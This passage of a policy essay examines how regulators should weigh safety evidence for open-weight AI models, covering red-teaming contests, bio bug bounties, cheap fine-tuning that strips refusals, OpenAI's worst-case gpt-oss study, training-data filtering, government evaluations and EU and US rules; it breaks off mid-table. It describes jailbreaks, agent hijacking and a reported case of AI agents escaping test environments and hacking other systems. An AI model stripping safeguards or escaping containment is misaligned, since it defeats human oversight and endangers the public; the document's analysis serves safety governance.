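The rule also assumes that trials are independent and representative, and contests violate both assumptions. Testers copy tricks from each other and try many versions of the same idea. If 1,000 attempts come from 50 people, and each person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together, then $n$ is closer to 50 than to 1,000, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

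Testers also choose whether to take part. Suppose one attacker in 200 knows a trick that always works. A random sample of 500 attackers would include at least one such person 92% of the time, so if none of them succeeded, that would be good evidence that the trick is rare. But people who know a valuable trick may prefer to keep it secret. If they are a tenth as likely as others to enter, a contest with 500 entrants has only a 22% chance of attracting one. A large prize, such as $50,000, gives people a reason to reveal what they know, though it does less to attract a hostile intelligence service.

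The panel at the 2024 event noticed a milder version of this problem. It thought it could judge all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. It expected a wider public to send more varied reports, which would need more specialised judges. Adding more hackers would therefore not have made the sample much more like the people who use OLMo, or like a biologist who wanted to misuse it.

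Rules and instructions narrow the trials further. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had an AI model follow each version to attack five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

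The wording of the instructions helped predict how often attacks worked, even though the attacker, its method and the targets stayed the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Success rates were also higher for very general and very specific descriptions of the harm than for those in between. Human testers may respond differently from an AI attacker, so the direction of these effects may not be the same in a contest. Still, a developer that reports a low failure rate without publishing its instructions omits something that may have affected the rate. Feffer and colleagues go further and call such results "uninterpretable".

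### Bounties and what they exclude

A bounty can avoid some of this vagueness by stating exactly what counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's questions about biological and chemical dangers. The prompt had to work from a clean chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a prompt that worked on five questions.

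Both programs excluded OpenAI's open weights. The 2025 bounty, which opened twenty days after OpenAI published gpt-oss, covered "GPT-5 only". The 2026 bounty covered GPT-5.5 within one desktop application. The exclusion makes some sense, because a prompt that defeats every refusal matters less against a model whose refusals an attacker can train away. But OpenAI was therefore offering rewards for breaking a model together with its moderation, which people lose or can switch off when they run open weights themselves. Regulators should check which models a company pays biologists to attack.

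Participants had to apply, and those in the 2025 program had to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable when a finding might help someone make a weapon, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether anyone else learns that a bounty succeeded. If nobody claims a bounty, outsiders can conclude only that no accepted participant both found the prompt and thought $25,000 was worth the effort.

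Meta's bounty follows software security practice, in which a bug is something like a leak of private data, and it apparently doesn't cover dangerous advice from a chatbot. The OLMo event used the broader idea of a "flaw" because a chatbot can harm people without a security breach, as it did when lawyers relied on cases a chatbot had invented.

### Legal protection and shared reporting

People who look for flaws without an invitation risk being punished for it. In software security, it took decades to establish that companies should thank hackers who report problems in good faith rather than have them prosecuted. *To Err is AI* warns that AI companies and testers could start out as enemies in the same way. It cites a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which links the lack of protections for researchers to research not being done.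 A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for honest testing, for instance by suing them or closing their accounts. *To Err is AI* recommends one even where a company has no formal program for receiving reports.

Open weights remove part of the problem for outside testers, though they may also help attackers. A developer can't close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under a licence that lets people modify the models freely. Testers may still have legal worries when a licence forbids certain uses, as Meta's does, because they have to make the model misbehave to show that it can.

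It does not tell the tester where to send the report. A flaw in a popular open model may affect the developer, the sites that host it and thousands of businesses, and the same flaw often exists in other models. At the closing symposium for the gpt-oss challenge, ndurner's favourite entry had used open weights to find a method that also exposed a weakness in o4-mini, a closed commercial model from OpenAI.

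The 2024 DEF CON event was partly a trial of Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's plan for coordinated disclosure, under which companies and testers across the industry would handle flaw reports the same way. The panel recommended recording reports in a public database, like the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities. Researchers were still working on the problem when *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI, appeared. A shared database would also help regulators see which flaws recurred across models, and whether a developer had released new weights with a fault that someone had already reported.

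### Where the fix goes

When a company runs the model itself, a vulnerability report can lead directly to a repair. The UK's AI Security Institute gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI wrote that some led to changes in its products, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its classifiers. The company can make such a repair once, on its own machines, and protect everyone who uses the service.

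Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can only offer them a better model, a better filter (as Meta told NTIA it would) or more careful documentation (as the Allen Institute did). Each of these works only if someone else acts on it. Hugging Face's counter for gpt-oss-20b showed 7.35 million downloads in April 2026, eight months after the challenge began, and an unknown number of those copies were running in products whose owners had not read any of the contest entries.

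Publishing a flaw is also riskier when nobody can recall the model. In ordinary software security, the person who finds a bug often gives the company time to fix it before telling the public. *To Err is AI* notes that disclosure may give attackers a guide to flaws before the developer has patched them. With open weights, that risk never ends for old copies, because the developer can't patch them. Keeping the flaw secret isn't much better, since a business can't protect itself against a problem it doesn't know about. The case for publishing is strongest for accidents like the deleted files, where the warning helps users and attackers gain little.

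### Applying the four questions

| Program | What did people test? | Could the model have failed? | Who decided what to publish? | Could a bad result have changed the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Unmodified models, through a chat interface | No pass mark | The organisers, with staff of two suppliers among the authors | Not for Llama 2, which was already public |
| DEF CON 2024 | OLMo combined with a filter | No pass mark for the model, only for reports | The Allen Institute and its partners | No |
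| gpt-oss challenge | The released weights, unaltered | No pass mark for the model, only for reports | Entrants for their own findings, OpenAI for the overall report | No |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Closed models with moderation | Yes, if one prompt got every question answered | OpenAI | OpenAI could still repair or withdraw the service |

Skilled people who attack a language model for long enough nearly always find flaws, whether or not the model was safe to publish. Learning only that a contest found flaws should therefore barely change a regulator's view of the release. The details of a flaw can matter much more. If an entrant had shown that gpt-oss-20b could guide a novice through making a pathogen, that would have been strong evidence against publishing it, though too late to stop the release.

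Holding the contest before release would help, but the developer can't give the weights to thousands of strangers without effectively releasing them. It could give them to a few vetted teams, but it would lose the number and variety of testers that make public events worth holding. It could instead let the public test the model through a chat interface, but it would learn little about what fine-tuning would do.

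A developer could avoid some of this by running the fine-tuning itself. Testers would send in training data, the company would train a copy of the model on it, and the testers would attack the result without having the weights. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service already do most of this for their customers. An outside body could set the pass mark and judge the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has done some of that as the main sponsor and judging partner of a contest run by the testing company Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped fund the contest. The institute's staff decided appeals when a tester disputed the automated judge's decision about whether an attack had worked.

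## Testing the weights with their safeguards removed

The public contests and bounties tested models as their developers had trained them. The most direct evidence about an open release comes from removing a model's safeguards, as an attacker could, and testing the modified model.

Testing a model with and without its safeguards can give opposite results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI researchers ran on gpt-oss before its release. When they asked the model detailed questions about creating a biological threat, it refused to answer and scored about zero. They then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The first score shows that the refusals worked, but it doesn't measure what the model knew.

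### The cost of removing refusals

NTIA's 2024 report relied on a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish also spent under $200 to undo the safety training of three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and a Mixtral model. The largest Llama then refused only about 1% of harmful requests but kept its general abilities.

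The price of removing the safeguards soon fell. *Badllama 3* (2024) put the computing cost at under $2.50 for the 70B version of Llama 3 and under 50 cents for the 8B version.

OpenAI used its latest safety training methods on gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, wrote in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who run any open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

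These experiments show that a model will answer, but they don't show that its answers are correct. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen may get the steps wrong, and Llama 2 probably often did in 2023. Showing that refusals can be removed cheaply is therefore not enough to show that a release is dangerous. The developer also has to find out what the model can do without them.

### What Meta tested before releasing Llama 3.1

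Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, including the 405B model that its employees had used in the hacking study. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reported that the company had found no "meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with the model. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta had worked with outside experts to compare the model's help with what people could get from the internet. The tests covered several stages of planning an attack and whether connecting the model to other tools would make it more useful.

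The Center for AI Policy credited Meta for running such tests voluntarily but objected that, as far as it could tell, Meta had tested only the version trained to behave safely. It called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

That criticism is wrong as a general claim, because Meta used less restricted versions of the model in both its phishing test and its study of human hackers. The criticism is stronger on biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy saw no evidence that Meta had tested the model for that risk with its guardrails removed, and Meta's announcement mentions no such test.

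Removing the safeguards before testing matters because a model that fails to help people may lack useful information, or may have it but refuse to share it. Suppose a model that never refused would raise novices' success rate by 20 percentage points, but the released version refuses nine in ten of the relevant requests. A study of the released version might find an increase of only about two points, which would be almost impossible to detect with a few dozen volunteers. Anyone who removed the refusals would get the full 20-point increase.

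Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI later made a similar complaint, writing that the developers of recent open models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, had estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI competes with both companies, and the complaint omits some of their work, such as the fine-tuning test that Google had described to NTIA. Others had the idea of testing weights with their safeguards removed before OpenAI did, but OpenAI published much more about its methods and results.

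### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the most harm that a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training system to make one copy of the model as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

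They compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level. At that level, a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, they also compared the altered models with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with other open models |
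|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a threat | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in lab procedures, even after extra training on that skill.

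Further training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. On professional-level puzzles, the altered model came within three percentage points of o3. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

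OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models they compared with gpt-oss or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

The conclusion also depended on when OpenAI did the comparison. At first the main open rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. The risk that gpt-oss would add had fallen because other companies had released stronger models.

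A marginal-risk assessment compares a model with those already available, so each release raises the baseline for the next. For that reason, Wallace and colleagues recommended that developers consider absolute risk too. By that measure, OpenAI's margin of safety was not large. The altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High for biology only weeks before it released gpt-oss.

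### Outside review and the decision to release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and some unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had one hour to question the researchers. OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. Some of these changed the experiment. For instance, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in lab procedures and wrote a new test with questions based on procedures that were not online.

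OpenAI also published the three urgent recommendations it did not adopt, with its reasons. One was to run all the evaluations with stronger supporting software, which can help a model make better use of its abilities. OpenAI had done this in some of them and expected little further gain. That may be right, but the study was meant to find the worst case, and stronger software might have produced worse results.

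This is the strongest example so far of a developer's own test that could have stopped a release. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI altered versions of gpt-oss to be dangerous and tested them against a threshold it had already defined. Its policy requires adequate safeguards for models that reach High, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it could not add safeguards to gpt-oss after release. Publishing the weights after a High result would have been very hard to reconcile with that policy.

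Wallace and colleagues described the final judgement as a "holistic process" that also involves considering possible threats and available safeguards, so reaching the threshold would not automatically have blocked release. They said their results had contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model had not reached High. OpenAI made the decision itself, with the outside reviewers advising on the method.

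Outsiders also can't check how hard OpenAI tried to make the model dangerous. The company withheld the altered weights, for good reason, and some of its training data and tests are private. Anyone can fine-tune the public weights and see whether they get a more dangerous model, but few independent groups have a million dollars to spend on computing, and they could start only after the release. Wallace and colleagues listed several ways they might have underestimated the danger. For example, their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training text.

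The effort behind such a test makes a big difference to what a regulator should conclude. Suppose a regulator is 80% confident that a release is safe, and safe models pass a worst-case test 90% of the time. If the developer's staff are skilled enough that only 20% of unsafe models pass, a pass should raise the regulator's confidence to 95%. If the staff are less resourceful than later attackers, and half of unsafe models pass, a pass should raise that confidence only to 88%.

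### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. If the model had never learned that knowledge, an attacker would have to teach it, which should be harder. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue that filtering such knowledge out of a model's training text can build safeguards that resist tampering.

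OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. After they trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. This shows that a regulator shouldn't give a developer much credit for filtering until someone has measured the effect. It doesn't refute the case for filtering, because halving some data is a much milder measure than removing it all. The researchers also saw a possible benefit, since an attacker might not gain much by putting back data whose removal made so little difference.

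Another weakness of filtering is that a model can look up facts online that its developer kept out of the weights. Most of the improvement in the altered biology model came from removing its refusals and training it to use a web browser.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a direct measurement of how filtering training data affected a model's hacking ability. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is a version of its earlier open model Kimi K3 with much more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during this training. It traced the improvement to security-related text in its general data and to security tasks in the later training. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

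Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often it could use them to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
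| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points that the extra training would otherwise have added to its score. People who download K3.1 Pro still get a far better hacking tool than K3. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out, because finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as fixing one.

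Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but it did not promise a harmless model. It also argued that open models help organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. By Moonshot's figures, the cuts to hacking ability made a difference under a marginal-risk test, because they left K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open model, while the unfiltered version would have been ahead of it.

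Few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard, and others could adopt the practice. But neither version in the comparison had gone through the kind of hostile fine-tuning that OpenAI tried. A regulator would also want to know how much it would cost to restore the missing 9.5 points through training. It may not cost much, because plenty of material about software security is public.

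### Tests the developer did not control

Meta, OpenAI and Moonshot all ran their own tests, but CAISI has tested several Chinese open models without payment or permission from their developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions designed to divert it from the user's task.

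A business choosing a customer service model should care about those numbers. They matter much less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker with the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI's own researchers had already trained away the refusals of gpt-oss, one of the four American models.

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but not of the American government's interests. President Trump had directed it to evaluate Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and when the results were announced, the Commerce Secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to look at which models and tests CAISI chose, as one would if a company had run the evaluation, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

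Open weights make this checking much easier. To assess Z.AI's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It didn't need Z.AI's cooperation, and the company could not watch the tests or change the model during them. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check its setup. It then tested the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.AI had reported no benchmark results. By contrast, CAISI needed special versions of closed American models, with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, to measure those models' full abilities.

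But CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in safeguards in place, whereas an attacker would remove them. It described its misuse results as a lower bound. Leaving the safeguards in place may not have mattered much for hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that required building a working attack on a piece of software. It matters more for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but it still refused some, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. A version with its refusals trained away might reveal more. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

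An outside test can also cover something the developer left out. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models on biology, but on hacking it compared it only with o3. When NIST's CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it included scores for gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528 on two hacking benchmarks. Gpt-oss scored higher than the DeepSeek model on both, 42.2% to 36.0% on one and 49.5% to 35.5% on the other. The release of gpt-oss may therefore have advanced the hacking abilities of open models, though CAISI's table didn't include all the open models available at the time. OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss was below its High level for hacking could still be true.

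Independent tests of open models usually come too late to affect the release. NIST (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, a month after the weights came out. Governments can also keep results to themselves. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalled in the online journal Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

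One test came before the weights were public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because they tested the model before its weights were public, the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run.

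UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. On a test of building attacks from known software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report put GLM-5.2 at about 21% on the same test, so a gap of two or three points between reports means little. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

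This was a warning by the marginal-risk standard, because K3 would add to what people could already do with open weights. Moonshot still published K3's weights, under a licence that, according to TechInformed, lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

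## What regulators did with the evidence

The British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 and publish a warning, but Moonshot decided whether to release the weights. The experts who drafted Europe's safety code for AI models remarked that Britain's institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". The remark appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

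How officials use safety evidence depends partly on their powers. It also depends on whether the developer must show that a release is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. In 2024, NTIA put the burden of proof on the government.

### NTIA's decision

NTIA advised the government in July 2024 not to restrict open weights for the time being, though it had not found the models safe. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and that a ban would make it harder to find out.

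NTIA recommended that officials gather evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and step in if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, and that proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might arrive only after someone had published it.

Meta had asked for roughly this outcome. It could fairly tell other governments that American officials had studied open weights and declined to restrict them, but not that its safety programs had persuaded those officials. NTIA thought that restrictions on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk", so a developer could have said nothing about safety and still been free to publish.

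The burden of proof can determine whether a release goes ahead. Suppose again that a regulator is initially 80% confident that a release is safe. If the law lets the regulator block a release only when it is at least 60% confident that the release is dangerous, this one goes ahead without any evidence from the developer. If the law instead requires 90% confidence in safety, learning that the developer runs a safety program is not enough, because that raises the regulator's confidence only to 81%. A pass on a demanding test raises it to 92%, which is enough. Developers therefore have much more reason to run the demanding test under the second rule.

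### Whose evidence NTIA cited

NTIA's report does not mention Purple Llama, Llama Guard, CyberSecEval or the DEF CON contest in its main text or its 286 endnotes. Meta's filing appears in two of the notes.

NTIA listed Meta among 17 commenters who wanted it to judge open models by their marginal risk. Commenters also disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, while Stability AI thought the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to eight or ten. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. NTIA cited this as a contrary view but still recommended that the government track the gap, which it called the "policymaking runway" because officials can restrict a capability effectively only before it appears in open weights.

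NTIA discussed the kinds of tools Meta had built but cited other organisations' work. It cited an article from the security company Wiz and another about the OWASP AI Exchange, an open-source guide to AI security, for cyber-defence toolkits, and a Mozilla project for auditing tools. It also argued that people who adapt an open model for one purpose can add better-targeted safeguards than the original developer could, such as filters for harmful mental health content in a therapy chatbot. This argument is close to Meta's case for Llama Guard, but NTIA named no filter and gave no figures on how well filters work.

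Meta's models got more attention than its safety tools. NTIA credited Llama 2 with enabling research on training models from human feedback. It also cited the experiment that removed the model's safeguards for less than $200, and a report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details.

| Developer | What NTIA drew on | What NTIA used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Two answers in its filing | Support for judging marginal risk, and doubt about predicting when open models catch up |
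| OpenAI | Its account of shutting out state-backed hackers, and its Preparedness Framework | A possible security advantage of closed models, and an example of a company's risk rules |
| Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Policy | Another example of a company's risk rules |
| Google | Its filing | Degrees of openness, the value of open models for safety research, and the danger of deepfakes and disinformation |
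| Microsoft | Its filing | Support for judging marginal risk, and a warning that some safeguards will fail despite reasonable precautions |

NTIA rarely used a developer's own safety work as evidence, but it did use OpenAI's account of the hackers. It accepted that keeping the models closed had helped, but took the hackers' use of them as a sign that adversaries might choose closed models even when open ones are available.

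NTIA also thought some companies' risk management frameworks could become a basis for wider industry norms. Both of its examples came from companies that kept their main models closed. It made this point while describing a hands-off policy that it did not recommend.

Endnotes are an imperfect guide to what persuades officials, since NTIA could not cite everything in the 332 comments it had. Still, Meta gave NTIA little to cite, because its filing described the company's tools without reporting how well they worked.

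### What NTIA wanted to know

NTIA agreed more with OpenAI than with Meta about safeguards. It thought fine-tuning limited their value in open models, and saw more promise in weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing it. OpenAI and Moonshot later tried this approach, with modest results.

NTIA was more hopeful about preventing accidents. It cited the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which separates harms that a model's deployers intend from those they don't, such as a security hole in a model used by a critical infrastructure operator. CISA thought developers could reduce unintended harms by building in protections, and NTIA agreed that these harms are easier to prevent than deliberate ones. Like GitHub's distinction between recklessness and malice, this supports free filters and secure-coding tests for the limited purpose of preventing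 unintended harms.

Meta had told NTIA that open release makes models safer because outsiders find their flaws. NTIA accepted much of this and added that access to the weights lets neutral third parties more readily "validate internal developer safety checks". It considered the weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for the most thorough kind. It also expected a system of outside evaluation to be difficult to set up, because evaluators use different methods and cannot always say how a model might fail.

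Such checking usually starts after release. To get evidence earlier, NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results be public as far as possible. In a note, it cited its earlier advice to use independent audits rather than rely solely on companies' self-assessments, because, it had argued, such audits provide "a check on false claims".

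In its report on open weights, NTIA said the government should encourage audits of certain closed models, and require them where it had the authority. NTIA reasoned that the best closed models show what open models will be able to do later, while officials still have time to respond.

NTIA still listed developers' own red-teaming results among the information officials would need, and Executive Order 14110 had already directed the government to collect some of them from companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

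The report's appendix gives an example of how evidence might lead to action. Officials and subject experts would test how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. A grid then matches each combination to possible responses:

- If it takes someone with a specialised doctorate, and suppliers of the materials are heavily regulated, the government might do nothing.
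- If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.
- If an average person could do it, even with heavily regulated materials, the only response listed is to restrict the models.

NTIA offered the grid as an illustration rather than a policy, but unlike Meta's filing, the grid sets out in advance which findings could lead to restrictions. A classifier would count for little as evidence under the grid, because a removable filter doesn't change who could make the weapon.

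### The European code

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if the model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The most powerful open models are therefore subject to the same safety duties as closed ones.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. However, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

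The code's safety chapter requires a developer to assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the European market. The developer must identify and analyse the risks, test the model, and decide whether the risks are acceptable by criteria it has already written down. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the model again. A company that offered only a free classifier and a prize contest would fall far short of this, because it could not determine from either whether the model met its criteria.

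According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also generally requires signatories to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model and to give them adequate access, including to the model's inner workings and to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Those versions matter most for open-weight models, because an attacker can cheaply produce something similar. To estimate the worst case as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, evaluators would also have to train the model for the dangerous task.

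The rule on outside evaluators has two exceptions. A signatory is exempt if it makes reasonable efforts to find evaluators and cannot. It is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code's standards, a judgement that rests partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The second exception could bring back the problems with benchmarks, because two models might score alike and differ in some danger the tests missed. If the earlier model was closed, its safety might also have depended on filters and monitoring that an open release would lack.

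A larger weakness is that each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could still choose a test that passes a convenient number of unsafe models, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. The code makes this harder to hide. As Samwald and colleagues set out, the developer must justify its criteria in a written framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

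The code was clearly written with open release in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a developer must protect its weights from theft until it releases the model publicly. The developer's report on the model, including the outside evaluations, is due before release. But the code also commits developers to monitoring their models afterwards, which is hard to do for copies running on other people's machines.

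The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI, the Chinese developers of many of the strongest open models.

A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but it has to prove its compliance another way. The Act allows either internal or outside testing, so such a company can argue that its own tests are enough. Meta had told NTIA that requiring specific measurements was premature. By not signing, Meta keeps more freedom to choose its evidence but must do more to convince the Commission.

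The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web (August 2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, it can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.)

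Open weights make the first of these powers easier to use, as CAISI found when it tested GLM-5.2. They make the second less effective because the Commission could keep a model out of products sold in Europe but couldn't delete the copies people already have.

The first formal cases may involve closed models. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

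It is also unclear how many developers the Commission can supervise closely. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk rules. In their statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the threshold updated and the AI Office's safety unit expanded to 100 people. With too few staff, the office would have to accept more of what developers told it without checking.

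### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The main American commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

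A developer's own program could satisfy the first of these commitments but not the second. It is hard to predict how much the audits will reveal, partly because the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them. An audit of internal controls may also show that a company follows its procedures without showing what a malicious user could do with its model. If Meta's procedures required staff to run CyberSecEval before each release, an auditor could confirm that they had run it, even if the test was too easy.

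The commitments on safety teams and auditors apply to six companies, at least three of which (Meta, Google and OpenAI) have published model weights. None of the six is a Chinese developer of open models.

Congress is considering stricter rules. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would leave to the developer:

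| Proposal | Main difference | What a developer's own program could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Provide evidence, with no binding federal standard to judge it against |
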